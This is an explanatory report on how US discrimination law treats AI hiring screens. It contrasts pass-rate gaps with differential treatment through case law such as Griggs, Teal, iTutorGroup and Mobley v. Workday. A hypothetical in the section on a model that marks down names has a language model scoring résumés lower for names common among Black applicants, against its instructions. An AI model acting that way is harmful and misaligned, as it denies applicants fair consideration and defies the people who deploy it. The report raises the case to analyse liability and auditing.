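# Disparate impact and differential treatment in AI hiring, and why the two are confused

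## Two different questions about a hiring screen

An AI hiring screen is software that scores job applicants and recommends which of them an employer should consider further. People who call such a screen discriminatory may mean that it passes a smaller share of one group than of another, such as 40% of the women who apply and 60% of the men. Or they may mean that it would give the same application a different result if the applicant's race or sex were different. The terms "disparate impact" and "disparate treatment" in US employment law correspond only loosely to these two complaints, and people who argue publicly about hiring software often treat evidence for one complaint as evidence for the other.

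### What the software does

*Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, a Brookings policy paper, divides hiring into four stages: sourcing (finding candidates), screening, interviewing and selection. Vendors sell software for all four but have put the most work into screening, which often matters most to applicants because it is the main filter they face.

The standard example is résumé scoring. A program gives each résumé a number for quality or fit, and a person usually makes the final choice from the list that remains. Sometimes people write the scoring rules by hand, with points for a phrase such as "product manager". In other products, the vendor uses machine learning to derive the rules from current employees' résumés and a measure of their job performance, such as sales figures. The program finds which words the successful employees tended to use and gives new applicants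 higher scores if their résumés contain those words. More recently, vendors have begun to build screening tools on language models, according to *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), an announcement from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI).

Other screens don't use résumés. The company HireVue builds assessments from video interviews, and the company pymetrics built them from games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about four million applications that went through the pymetrics process between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people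 in its database. The model scored each new applicant between 0 and 1. The output was "recommend" for scores above 0.5 and "do not recommend" for scores below it.

On average, 41.8% of applications missed that cutoff. Bommasani and colleagues count these as rejections. They could not see what hiring managers did with the recommendations, but the average position drew 2,404 applications, far more than anyone was going to read by hand.

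Whatever goes into a screen, its output can be reduced to a list of who advances and who does not. A group's pass rate, which legal texts call the selection rate, is the share of its applicants who advance.

### How many employers use one

The most widely repeated figure for the use of AI in hiring is 90%. Stanford HAI says that 90% of US employers use AI screening tools, and Bommasani and colleagues write that over 90% rely on hiring algorithms to screen or rank applicants. The number comes from *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues from Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture, where it had a narrower meaning.

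Fuller and colleagues surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany in January and February 2020, at firms with at least 50 employees. Of these firms, 63% had recruitment management software (75% in the United States). More than 90% reported using the software to filter or rank candidates, which must mean 90% of the firms that had it, or somewhat under six in ten of those surveyed. Not all of this software was AI as people now understand the term. It counted even if it only applied a fixed rule, such as discarding any résumé with an employment gap of more than six months, which almost half the companies did.

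More recent surveys give very different numbers, depending on whom they ask and what they ask about. SHRM, the main US association of human resources staff, polled its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026* and found that 27% of organizations used AI in recruiting. That includes tasks such as scheduling interviews and placing job ads, so the share that screen applicants with AI should be lower. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper based on a nationally representative survey, found that 18% of firms used AI in any business function between November 2025 and January 2026. If respondents recognized the AI inside the products they buy, at most 18% of firms used AI in hiring.

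Polls by companies that sell résumé services give much higher figures than the Census survey. In a Resume Genius poll of 1,500 US hiring managers and members of hiring teams, 87% said they used AI somewhere in recruitment and 58% said they used it to screen résumés. In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026), 73% of 1,000 human resources employees reported using AI in hiring decisions. These polls count people who do the hiring, who are concentrated in firms that hire a lot, while the Census survey counts firms, most of which are small and hire rarely.

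None of these surveys measures the share of applications that pass through an AI screen, which would be more useful to an applicant than the share of employers that use one. The share of applications is probably a good deal higher. SHRM found AI in the human resources departments of 60% of organizations with 5,000 or more employees, against 33% of those with fewer than 100. The Census figure rises from 18% to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Over 60% of the Fortune 100 were using HireVue's algorithms by May 2023, according to a trade report that Bommasani and colleagues cite. The evidence suggests that a minority of US employers screen with AI, including many of those that receive the most applications.

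### Four rules for the same applicants

An employer, regulator or rejected applicant who wants to know whether one of these screens is fair has two questions to answer. Do groups pass at different rates? Would the same application get a different result if only the applicant's race or sex changed?

The answer to one question does not determine the answer to the other, as a small example shows. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for the same job. In group A, 60 hold a certificate, and in group B, 40 do. In each group, 50 have two years' experience. Four different screens are each applied to all 200 applicants. When a screen passes only some of the people in a category, it picks them at random.

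| Rule | Who passes | Pass rate, A | Pass rate, B | B's rate divided by A's | Would changing only the group change an applicant's chances? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone with the certificate | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | No |
| 2 | Everyone with the certificate, plus 20 of B's 60 applicants without it | 60% | 60% | 1.00 | Yes, for those without the certificate |
| 3 | A's 60 certificate holders and 30 of B's 40 | 60% | 30% | 0.50 | Yes, for those with the certificate |
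| 4 | Everyone with two years' experience | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | No |

Under Rule 1, the ratio of pass rates is 0.67. A rule of thumb in federal guidelines treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Yet the screen doesn't use group membership. It passes applicants who hold the certificate and fails everyone else, so changing an applicant's group from A to B on the form wouldn't change the result. The whole gap arises because the two groups hold the certificate at different rates.

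Under Rule 2 the two groups pass at the same rate, so anyone who checked only pass rates would find no problem. But an applicant without the certificate has no chance of passing in group A and a one-in-three chance in group B. The 40 people in group A without the certificate have a complaint they did not have under Rule 1. They are worse off than people in group B with the same application, only because of their group.

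Rule 3 has both faults. Every certificate holder in A passes, while a holder in B has a three in four chance of passing. The gap in pass rates is 30 percentage points. Twenty of those points would exist under Rule 1 too, because fewer people in B hold the certificate. The other ten come from rejecting ten certificate holders in B who would have passed in A. Rule 4 has neither fault, because it screens only for experience, which is equally common in both groups.

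So every combination of answers is possible, and neither answer logically implies the other. In practice the two are often connected. A screen that marks down one group will lower that group's pass rate, as with the ten missing people under Rule 3, unless something else makes up for it. A gap in pass rates is therefore a reason to look for different treatment, but it cannot establish that different treatment occurred.

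The two questions also require different evidence. Pass rates can be calculated from each applicant's group and result alone, but they do not show how the screen reached those results. A screen that ignored certificates and drew 60 names from A and 40 from B at random would have the same pass rates as Rule 1, but it would give every applicant in B a worse chance than an otherwise identical applicant in A. To tell this screen from Rule 1, someone has to compare matching applications from A and B, or submit the same application twice with only the group changed.

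That kind of comparison can also miss things. An investigator who used it on Rule 1 would find perfect consistency and could miss that B's applicants pass two-thirds as often as A's. Under Rule 2, the result depends on which applications the investigator tests as well as what they change in them, because the different treatment falls entirely on people without the certificate. Testing only applications with the certificate would reveal no difference.

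The games-based screen from pymetrics is a real case that resembles Rule 1. The models took gameplay as their input, and the same gameplay always got the same score from the same model, so changing only the race on an applicant's file would not have changed the score. Bommasani and colleagues still found that, for some positions, Black or Asian applicants passed at substantially lower rates than the group with the highest pass rate.

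Neither question is about whether the screen picks good workers. If the job is driving a forklift and the certificate is a forklift license, Rule 1 looks reasonable despite the gap, but it would be hard to defend for a filing job. Rule 4 treats everyone alike and passes both groups equally, but requiring two years' experience might still be useless.

### Three notions and two legal terms

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against employment discrimination, covering race, color, religion, sex and national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the main federal agency that enforces it and the other federal laws against job discrimination, such as the one on age. A protected group is a group of people who share a trait that these laws forbid employers to discriminate on. For race and sex, every group is protected, men as much as women, so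 the people in A who lose out under Rule 2 could have a legal complaint as well as a moral one.

Lawyers divide discrimination claims into two types, disparate impact and disparate treatment. Under disparate impact, a neutral practice that passes one protected group less often can be unlawful even if nobody meant to discriminate. SHRM's guide for employers, *What are disparate impact and disparate treatment?*, gives the example of a test that all applicants take but that disproportionately eliminates certain minority applicants. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, in which an employer treats someone worse because of a protected trait. SHRM's example is an employer who tests only certain minority applicants on a particular skill.

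Whether changing only the applicant's race or sex would change the result is a question about cause and effect, and it belongs under neither heading. If the answer is yes, this report calls it differential treatment, meaning a different result for applications that are the same except for a protected trait or a signal of it, such as a name. An experiment can establish differential treatment without anyone knowing what the employer or vendor intended, whereas disparate treatment depends on intent. People tend to confuse the two because the names are so similar and because an employer who intends to discriminate will often do it by treating like applications differently.

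Differential treatment and intent to discriminate can each occur without the other. A résumé scorer might learn from an employer's past hires to give lower marks to names common among Black applicants, without anyone at the employer or the vendor asking for this or knowing about it. Changing the name changes the score, so there is differential treatment, but it is hard to point to anyone who intended it. In another case, a manager might adopt Rule 1 for a job that does not need the certificate because he would rather not hire people in B and knows that fewer of them hold one. Any two like applications get the same result, and an experiment that switched A and B on the forms would show no difference. But the manager still intends to discriminate, which is what disparate treatment is about.

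The two notions are easy to confuse in practice. The Brookings paper examined 18 vendors of hiring assessments and found that they typically avoid disparate treatment by keeping race and gender out of their models' inputs. This stops a model from using the trait directly, but the results could still change with the applicant's race or sex, since a résumé usually includes a name, which can suggest either.

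"Disparate impact" is also used inconsistently. Brookings applies the term to the gap in pass rates, and SHRM notes that people sometimes say "adverse impact" instead. Here, "adverse impact" means the statistical finding that one group's pass rate is substantially lower, and "disparate impact" means the legal claim that begins with this finding. An employer can defend against the claim by showing that the practice serves a real business need, so Rule 1 could have adverse impact and still be lawful. Bommasani and colleagues say of their own results that adverse impact can be enough to open an investigation but does not by itself make an employer's conduct illegal.

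Whether a complaint alleges disparate impact or intentional discrimination now also affects who is likely to pursue it. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the EEOC to give low priority to enforcement based solely on disparate impact. SHRM points out that the order cannot change the text of Title VII and that individuals can still bring disparate-impact claims in court. An applicant whom Rule 1 rejected may therefore have to sue without the agency's help. The order does not change enforcement against intentional discrimination.

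## Disparate treatment: discrimination by intent

Section 703(a)(1) of Title VII bars employers from refusing to hire someone, or otherwise discriminating against them, "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin." Disparate-treatment claims rest on this clause, which does not contain the word "intent". The intent requirement comes from the courts, and the standard definition of disparate treatment is in a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977).

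According to that footnote, disparate treatment occurs when an employer "simply treats some people less favorably than others because of" a protected trait. Proof of a discriminatory motive is "critical", although courts can sometimes infer the motive from the difference in treatment alone. Under the footnote, disparate-treatment and disparate-impact claims may rest on the same set of facts.

Discrimination can be intentional without being hostile. In *UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker had barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, because lead could harm a fetus. The Supreme Court treated this as intentional sex discrimination. The policy sorted workers by sex, and its protective purpose did not make it neutral.

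Under Section 703(m), which Congress added in 1991, an applicant has to show only that a protected trait was "a motivating factor" in the decision, even if other factors contributed. The U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed in *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013) about whether this standard covers retaliation, but both sides accepted it for discrimination. Suppose a recruiter takes five points off every Black applicant's score, and the cutoff is 70. A Black applicant whose answers earn 72 points fails because of the deduction. One whose answers earn 50 would have failed anyway, but race was still a factor. The employer has broken the law in both cases, although it can avoid paying damages to the second applicant by proving that the result would have been the same without the deduction.

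The federal age law has no such provision. An older applicant has to show that age was the "but-for" cause, meaning the employer would have decided differently if the applicant had been younger. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on the age law's similar wording when it required but-for cause for retaliation claims in *Nassar*.

### Proving intent in an individual case

Sometimes there is direct evidence, such as a remark or document that gives the protected trait as the reason. *Teamsters* concerned a trucking company whose long-distance drivers were almost all white. Feliberto Trujillo, who worked on the loading dock in Denver, applied to become one in 1967. A personnel officer told him that being a Chicano was one strike against him, and that the officer knew of no Chicano driver in the system. In software, the equivalent would be a line of code that rejects people over a certain age, or a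 written instruction to a language model to prefer men.

Most applicants have nothing like this, so they rely on circumstantial evidence and a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corporation v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a Black civil rights activist, had lost his job at the company and joined illegal protests against it, claiming that its employment practices were racist. When the company later advertised for workers, he applied, and it rejected him because of the protests. The test has three steps:

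1. The applicant shows that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified for an open job, that the employer rejected him, and that it kept looking for people with his qualifications.
2. The employer gives a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason for the rejection.
3. The applicant shows that this reason is a pretext, meaning a cover for discrimination.

The first step rules out the most common innocent explanations, which are that the applicant was unqualified or that there was no vacancy. Courts have adapted this step for traits other than race. The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981) established that at the second step the employer only has to explain its reason clearly. It does not have to prove that the reason was the real one. The applicant bears the burden of proving discrimination throughout.

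An AI screen makes the second step easy for the employer, who can say that the applicant scored 0.42 and the cutoff was 0.5. This is probably true, so the applicant will struggle to show that it is a pretext. He needs to know what produced the score, and the vendor may be the only one who can find out.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote in 2025 that the test's pretext step "demands more than the text of Title VII," as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Two Justices Back Critics of Pretext in Job Discrimination Test*. Under section 703(m), an employer whose stated reason is true can still lose if race was also a factor. A résumé score that depends mostly on skills and slightly on the applicant's name would fit that description if the employer is responsible for the name's effect.

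Courts still use the *McDonnell Douglas* test. On January 12, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear a case seeking to overrule it, according to JD Supra's *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects the Opportunity to Overturn McDonnell Douglas*. An appeals court later kept the test, but two of the three judges wrote that they would welcome a case designed to end it, according to The Employer Handbook's *Two Judges Just Volunteered to Kill a 50-Year-Old Discrimination Standard* (2026).

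### Hiring numbers as evidence of intent

The government can also sue over a "pattern or practice" of discrimination. It then has to prove that discrimination was the employer's "standard operating procedure" rather than occasional. In these cases, gaps in hiring numbers can serve as evidence of intent.

In March 1971, the company in *Teamsters* had 1,828 line drivers, of whom eight were Black and five had Spanish surnames. All eight Black line drivers had joined after the litigation began. In Atlanta, where just over half of the residents were Black, all 57 line drivers were white. Across the company, 62% of white drivers were line drivers and the rest were lower-paid city drivers. Among Black and Spanish-surnamed drivers, 7% were line drivers. The government also presented testimony about more than 40 specific incidents, including Trujillo's.

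The U.S. Supreme Court found this sufficient. Title VII does not require a racially balanced workforce, but the Court explained that the numbers still mattered because an employer that doesn't discriminate should, over time, have a workforce that resembles the population it hires from, unless something else explains the difference. A large and lasting imbalance is therefore "often a telltale sign of purposeful discrimination".

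Whether an imbalance is large depends on the comparison group, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) shows. Hazelwood, a school district in the suburbs of St. Louis, hired 405 teachers over two school years, 15 of them Black. The government wanted to compare that share with the share of Black teachers in the whole area, including the city. Hazelwood wanted to leave out the city, whose school district had a policy of trying to keep its teaching staff half Black.

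| Comparison group | Black share of teachers | Expected Black hires out of 405 | Actual | Shortfall in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis city and county | 15.4% | 62 | 15 | About 6.5 |
| County without the city | 5.7% | 23 | 15 | About 1.7 |

A standard deviation measures how far a number typically differs from its expected value by chance. For *n* hires from a pool in which a share *p* is Black, it is √(*np*(1 − *p*)). With the county figure, that is √(405 × 0.057 × 0.943), or about 4.7 teachers, so a shortfall of eight is about 1.7 standard deviations. Under the Court's rule of thumb, a difference of more than two or three standard deviations casts doubt on the idea that race played no part. By that standard, only the government's comparison was strong evidence.

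The Court sent the case back to the trial judge to decide which comparison was right. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented. He thought the government had already proved its case, because even Hazelwood's preferred figure implied that the district should have hired more Black teachers than it did, and the district had offered almost no evidence of its own.

Neither side had clear records of how many Black teachers had applied, though the Court said such data would be "very relevant". An employer that screens applicants with AI usually has a record of every application and result, so it can calculate pass rates directly if it also knows or can estimate applicants' race.

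But pass rates from software don't always support the inference the Court drew in *Teamsters*, which depends on there being no other good explanation for the gap. When managers choose people at their own discretion and almost never choose a Black driver, bias is a natural explanation. When a screen passes everyone with a certificate, as Rule 1 did in the earlier example, the certificate requirement explains the gap. The remaining question is why the employer chose that requirement, and the gap alone is weak evidence of the reason. In a disparate-impact case, by contrast, the applicant has to prove the gap as part of the claim, whatever the employer's reasons. The same pass rates can therefore appear in both kinds of case, which is one reason people confuse the two.

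### The age cutoff at iTutorGroup

The clearest example of alleged disparate treatment by hiring software involves a simple program. Three companies operating as iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC (2022) sued them under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, alleging that in 2020 they had programmed their application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. According to the agency, the software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants.

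One applicant reportedly exposed the rule by changing her birth date. According to an article about the EEOC's complaint in the trade publication HR Dive, she applied with her real date of birth and the company immediately rejected her. About a day later she submitted the same information with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview.

This paired test used only one pair, but it is unusually persuasive for its size because a fixed rule gives the same answer every time, while a human recruiter might have read the two applications in different moods. The result also matches the but-for standard in the age law, since she would have got the interview if she had been younger. Still, the two applications show only that the birth date mattered. The case is one of disparate treatment because the companies allegedly programmed the cutoff, which would mean someone chose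 to reject people for their age.

The companies agreed to pay $365,000, according to the EEOC (2023), or less than $1,825 each if all of the more than 200 applicants took an equal share. The settlement did not establish that the companies had discriminated. They denied all the allegations, and the consent decree in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, contains no admission of wrongdoing or findings of fact. If the companies start hiring tutors in the US again, the decree bars them from screening applicants by age or sex, or asking for their birth dates before a job offer. The EEOC had sued only over age, but the alleged rule would have screened out a 57-year-old woman but not a 57-year-old man.

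The court never had to consider the cutoff. The companies argued that their tutors were independent contractors, whom the age law does not protect. The docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of civil rights cases, shows that the two sides planned to gather evidence on that question first and on the rejections later, but they settled before the second stage. If the companies had won on the tutors' status, the age claim would have failed, however clear the evidence of differential treatment.

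Many reports called this the EEOC's first case about AI discrimination in hiring. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC's Settlement Challenging Simple Algorithm Provides Warning for Employers Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a note from a law firm that advises employers, points out that the complaint never mentioned AI. The software needed only a date-of-birth field and a rule for using it. When the EEOC filed the suit, its chair, Charlotte Burrows, said, "Even when technology automates the discrimination, the employer is still responsible." That principle is easier to accept when the employer wrote the rule than when nobody did.

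### A model that marks down names

Suppose an employer asks a language model to score résumés from 0 to 100, with a cutoff of 70, and tells it to ignore race. The model gives the same résumé 72 points under a name common among white people and 67 under a name common among Black people. The employer doesn't know about the difference and would object to it. This is differential treatment, but it is much less clear whether the employer has committed disparate treatment.

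The argument that an employer can commit disparate treatment without knowing it begins with the words of the statute. If an employer refuses to interview a Black applicant but would have interviewed the same person under a white-sounding name, then on a plain reading it rejected him "because of" his race. Section 703(a)(1) does not require the employer to have known this.

A comparison with human recruiters also supports liability. If a recruiter took five points off Black applicants' scores against company policy, the company could not defeat a disparate-treatment claim by citing that policy. Hazelwood had an official policy of hiring "regardless of race, color or creed", and the case against it continued. It would be odd if an employer could avoid liability by replacing the recruiter with software that did the same thing.

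The main opposing argument is that software, unlike a recruiter, has no motive. When a recruiter discriminates, courts can attribute the recruiter's motive to the company. A language model produces a lower score because of patterns in its training text. Unless someone at the employer or the vendor wanted that result, there is no discriminatory motive to attribute, and the Supreme Court called proof of motive "critical" in *Teamsters*. *Johnson Controls* doesn't remove the need for that proof here, because the company in that case knew that its policy sorted people by sex, even though its reason was benign.

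Defenders of the narrower view can add that disparate impact law already covers unintended discrimination. It lets an employer defend a practice as a business necessity, a defense the statute rules out for intentional discrimination. If every unintended effect of an applicant's name counted as disparate treatment, employers who had tried to be fair would lose that defense.

Disparate impact might not cover this case either, because it requires a gap between groups and the name penalty might not produce one. The model could also give extra points for something more common on Black applicants' résumés, leaving the overall pass rates equal. An applicant who lost an interview because of his name would then have trouble bringing either claim. This seems to me the best reason for courts to interpret disparate treatment broadly, though it is more an argument about what the law should cover than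 about what it covers now.

The employer's position gets weaker once it learns about the name effect. Suppose an audit reveals the five-point difference and the employer keeps using the model because it is cheap. The employer may still not want to exclude Black applicants, but it now knowingly uses a screen that takes race into account. Its conduct is closer to the written age cutoff than to Rule 1. A court could reasonably infer intent from the decision to keep using the model, though it would not have to.

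No US court appears to have decided whether an employer commits disparate treatment when a model responds to race against the employer's instructions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a pending suit against a vendor of screening software, the judge dismissed the intentional discrimination claims in 2024 but let the disparate-impact claims continue. In 2023 guidance, as reported by HR Dive, the EEOC warned that an employer could be liable if a vendor's tool resulted in either type of discrimination, even if the vendor had wrongly assured the employer that it did not. This suggests the agency thought employers could be liable for disparate treatment by a tool they believed to be fair, but the guidance does not bind courts.

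The answer affects whether an applicant can expect the government's help, because the EEOC gives disparate-impact claims low priority. It will prioritize charges of intentional discrimination that mention AI or other hiring technology, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Applicants therefore have a reason to describe a software problem as intentional whenever they plausibly can.

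### What a paired test can prove in court

A paired test submits matched applications that differ only in a signal of a protected trait, usually the name. If the results differ consistently, that is good evidence that the signal affected them. The test can be especially useful at the third step of *McDonnell Douglas*. If an employer says it rejected an applicant for weak experience, that explanation is hard to defend when the same experience passes under another name. The test has to use the same software version, settings and job as the disputed decision, or the employer can argue that the results are irrelevant to it.

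Even a convincing result does not by itself prove disparate treatment, because it does not show what anyone intended. The code would provide evidence of intent in the age cutoff example. With the language model, an applicant would want to know what instructions the employer gave, what the vendor told the employer about bias, and what the employer did after learning of any problem.

A paired test is not always necessary. The government won *Teamsters* with employment figures and testimony rather than matched applications. A test that records only who passes can also miss a violation. The Black applicant whose answers earned 50 points would fail even without the recruiter's five-point deduction, but race was still a factor in the decision. Comparing the scores would reveal the deduction.

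Some intentional discrimination leaves no difference for a paired test to find. An example is the manager described earlier, who required an irrelevant certificate to keep out group B. To prove that intent, an applicant would need other evidence, such as the manager's emails, testimony from colleagues, or signs that he knew the job did not require the certificate.

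## Disparate impact: unequal effects without intent

A manager might also require an irrelevant certificate out of habit, without knowing that fewer people in group B hold it. The applicants he rejects cannot prove intent, because there was none, but they may still have a disparate-impact claim.

### Diplomas and aptitude tests at Duke Power

The theory of disparate impact comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power's generating plant in Draper, North Carolina, had 95 employees, 14 of whom were Black, and 13 of those 14 sued. Until 1965 the company had employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where even the top job paid less than any job in the plant's four other departments.

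The company dropped that policy in 1965, but its other requirements had a similar effect. Since 1955 it had required a high school diploma for new employees in every department except Labor. In 1965 it extended the diploma requirement to workers who wanted to transfer out of Labor. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, it also began requiring new employees outside Labor to pass two aptitude tests. Two months later it let current employees without a diploma transfer to the better departments if they passed a general intelligence test and a mechanical comprehension test. The pass marks were close to the national median for high school graduates, so about half of graduates would have failed.

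| Requirement | White people who met it | Black people who met it | Black rate divided by white rate | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school diploma | 34% | 12% | 0.35 | Men in North Carolina, 1960 census |
| Aptitude tests | 58% | 6% | 0.10 | Another case before the EEOC, with a set of tests that included Duke Power's |

None of these figures describes Duke Power's own applicants. The gaps are so large that this probably didn't matter, and the lower-court judges had already agreed that white workers did far better on the company's requirements. In a closer case, a court would want figures for the people who applied.

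The appeals court had found that the company adopted the requirements without meaning to discriminate and applied them to Black and white workers alike. The court had already ruled for the Black workers who joined before the diploma rule, because white workers hired at the same time never had to meet it. For everyone hired later, the requirements worked like Rule 1 in the earlier example, and a paired test that changed only a worker's race would have found no difference.

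The Supreme Court did not reopen the question of intent, although the company's introduction of the tests on the day the law took effect looks suspicious. It even cited, as a sign of good faith, that the company paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. The company still lost because, according to the Court, Congress had aimed Title VII at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation," and an employer has to show that a requirement with unequal effects relates to the job.

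Duke Power couldn't show this. A vice president testified that the company thought the requirements would generally improve its workforce, but nobody had studied whether they did. White employees without diplomas who were hired before the company required them had continued to do their jobs well and win promotions.

The Court also said that employers could keep using tests and that Congress had not required them to prefer less qualified applicants because of their race. If the diploma had predicted who could do the work, the company could have kept the requirement despite the gap.

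### From *Griggs* to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

Over the next two decades, the Supreme Court decided what each side had to prove. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), it said that a worker could win even if a test was job-related, by showing that another selection method would serve the employer's purpose with less effect on one race.

*Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) extended disparate impact theory beyond tests and diplomas. Clara Watson, a Black bank employee in Texas, applied for four promotions, and each time the bank chose a white candidate. The bank had no formal criteria and relied on its supervisors' judgment. The Court decided that workers could also challenge such discretionary decisions for their effects, because otherwise an employer could escape *Griggs* by replacing its test with a manager's opinion.

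A year later, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court made these cases much harder to win. The employers ran salmon canneries in Alaska, where most of the unskilled workers were Filipino or Alaska Native and most of the workers in better-paid jobs were white. By five votes to four, the justices rejected a comparison of the two workforces because it did not show how many nonwhite people were qualified for the better jobs. The majority also required workers to identify the specific practice that caused a gap. The employer then only had to offer evidence of a legitimate business reason, and the workers had to disprove it.

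Congress reversed part of this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. It kept the requirement to identify a specific practice but gave employers the burden of proving their justification. Section 703(k) of Title VII now sets out three steps:

1. The applicant proves that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer can defend the practice by proving that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity."
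3. Even if the employer proves this, the applicant can win by showing that there is a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the employer's purpose with a smaller gap, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

The statute uses "disparate impact" for the gap that the applicant proves at the first step. This report calls that gap adverse impact. Readers told that a screen "has a disparate impact" could easily conclude that it is illegal, when the applicant may have completed only the first step of the case.

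The second and third steps can decide the case even when the pass rates are the same. Suppose Rule 1, which passes 60% of group A and 40% of group B, is a requirement to hold a forklift license. The employer should lose if the job is filing and will probably win if the job is driving a forklift. But even in the forklift case, the employer could lose if the applicant can point to a short driving test that identifies safe drivers equally well, costs no more, and passes 55% of A and 50% of B, and the employer refuses to switch to it.

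The remedies also differ. An applicant who wins a disparate-impact case can get back pay or a court order to end the practice. Only someone who proves intentional discrimination can also get compensatory damages, for harms such as emotional distress, or punitive damages.

### Why the first screen matters on its own

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court rejected the defense, which employers sometimes raise, that balanced final hires excuse a gap at one stage. Connecticut required employees to pass a written exam to become permanent supervisors in its welfare department. Four Black employees who were already provisional supervisors failed the exam and sued. The state then promoted some of those who had passed, making an effort to include Black candidates.

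| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed the exam | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Won promotion | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) | 1.70 |

In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), four Black employees sued the state after failing a written test required for promotion. White candidates had passed the test at a higher rate, but Black candidates were promoted at a higher rate overall. The Supreme Court let the suit continue, by five votes to four, because Title VII protects each person's opportunity to compete. The promotion of 11 other Black candidates did not help the four who had failed.

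The dissenters thought the majority had confused the two theories of discrimination. They argued that disparate treatment is about how an employer treats an individual, while disparate impact is about results for a group, and here the group had done well. The objection is reasonable, since the four employees needed a group statistic to bring their claim. But the dissenters' approach would have let the state keep an exam that might have had nothing to do with the job, as long as it made up for the exam's effects later.

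*Teal* matters for AI screening because the software usually evaluates applicants before managers do. Suppose a screen passes 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 40 of 100 from group B, and managers then hire six people from each group. The 60 people in group B whom the software rejected never reached a manager, and they can challenge the screen even though the final hiring rates are equal.

It is less clear how *Teal* applies to software that only gives advice. Nobody who failed Connecticut's pass-fail exam could go further. If a recruiter can ignore a low score, the employer may argue that the score excluded no one. The answer should depend on how often recruiters interview people with low scores, so the employer's records matter more than the software.

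### The complaint against Workday

The most important test of these rules for AI is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley filed in February 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. His résumé shows that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies using Workday's screening tools, and every application failed.

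Some details suggest that software made the decisions. Mobley says he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. He also applied for a job at Hewlett Packard that required the same qualifications as the role he already held there as a contractor, and the company rejected him the following month.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley rewrite it. She found that his own experience was not enough to show a broad disparity and that it was unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" he was challenging, according to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

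The rewritten complaint was more successful. On July 12, 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the disparate-impact claims on race, age and disability continue. She found that Mobley had identified a specific practice, the use of algorithmic tools to screen applicants. Although employers could set the tools up differently, he had plausibly alleged that they all shared a discriminatory component. As evidence that the tools caused a disparity, she cited his rejections across many industries, their timing, and his allegation that Workday trained its systems on biased data.

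This reasoning is weakest on the disparity. Lin likened Mobley's rejections to one employer rejecting more than 100 qualified applicants like him. But Mobley's applications all shared one résumé, so any weakness in it would count against him every time. His results also don't show how often white or younger applicants pass. They were enough at this stage only because a plaintiff doesn't have to prove the claim yet, just allege facts that make it plausible.

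The order also shows how easily people mix up the two theories. While discussing disparate impact, Lin refers to Mobley's "disparate treatment claims," apparently by mistake. She also infers that the tools may have rejected him because of a protected trait, an inference that would fit a complaint about differential treatment at least as well as one about pass rates.

Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had discriminated intentionally by race and age. She accepted that the software could have inferred Mobley's race and age from his college and graduation year, but found that he had alleged no facts suggesting that Workday wanted it to discriminate. Mobley argued that Workday knew about the tools' effects, but under the appeals court's precedents, knowing that a policy hurts one group is not the same as intending that harm. He can ask to restore these claims if he finds evidence of intent.

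That ruling does not settle the earlier example of an employer that keeps using a model after learning that it lowers the scores of applicants with names common among Black people. That employer knows that a signal of race changes individual scores, while Workday allegedly knew only that its tools affected groups unequally.

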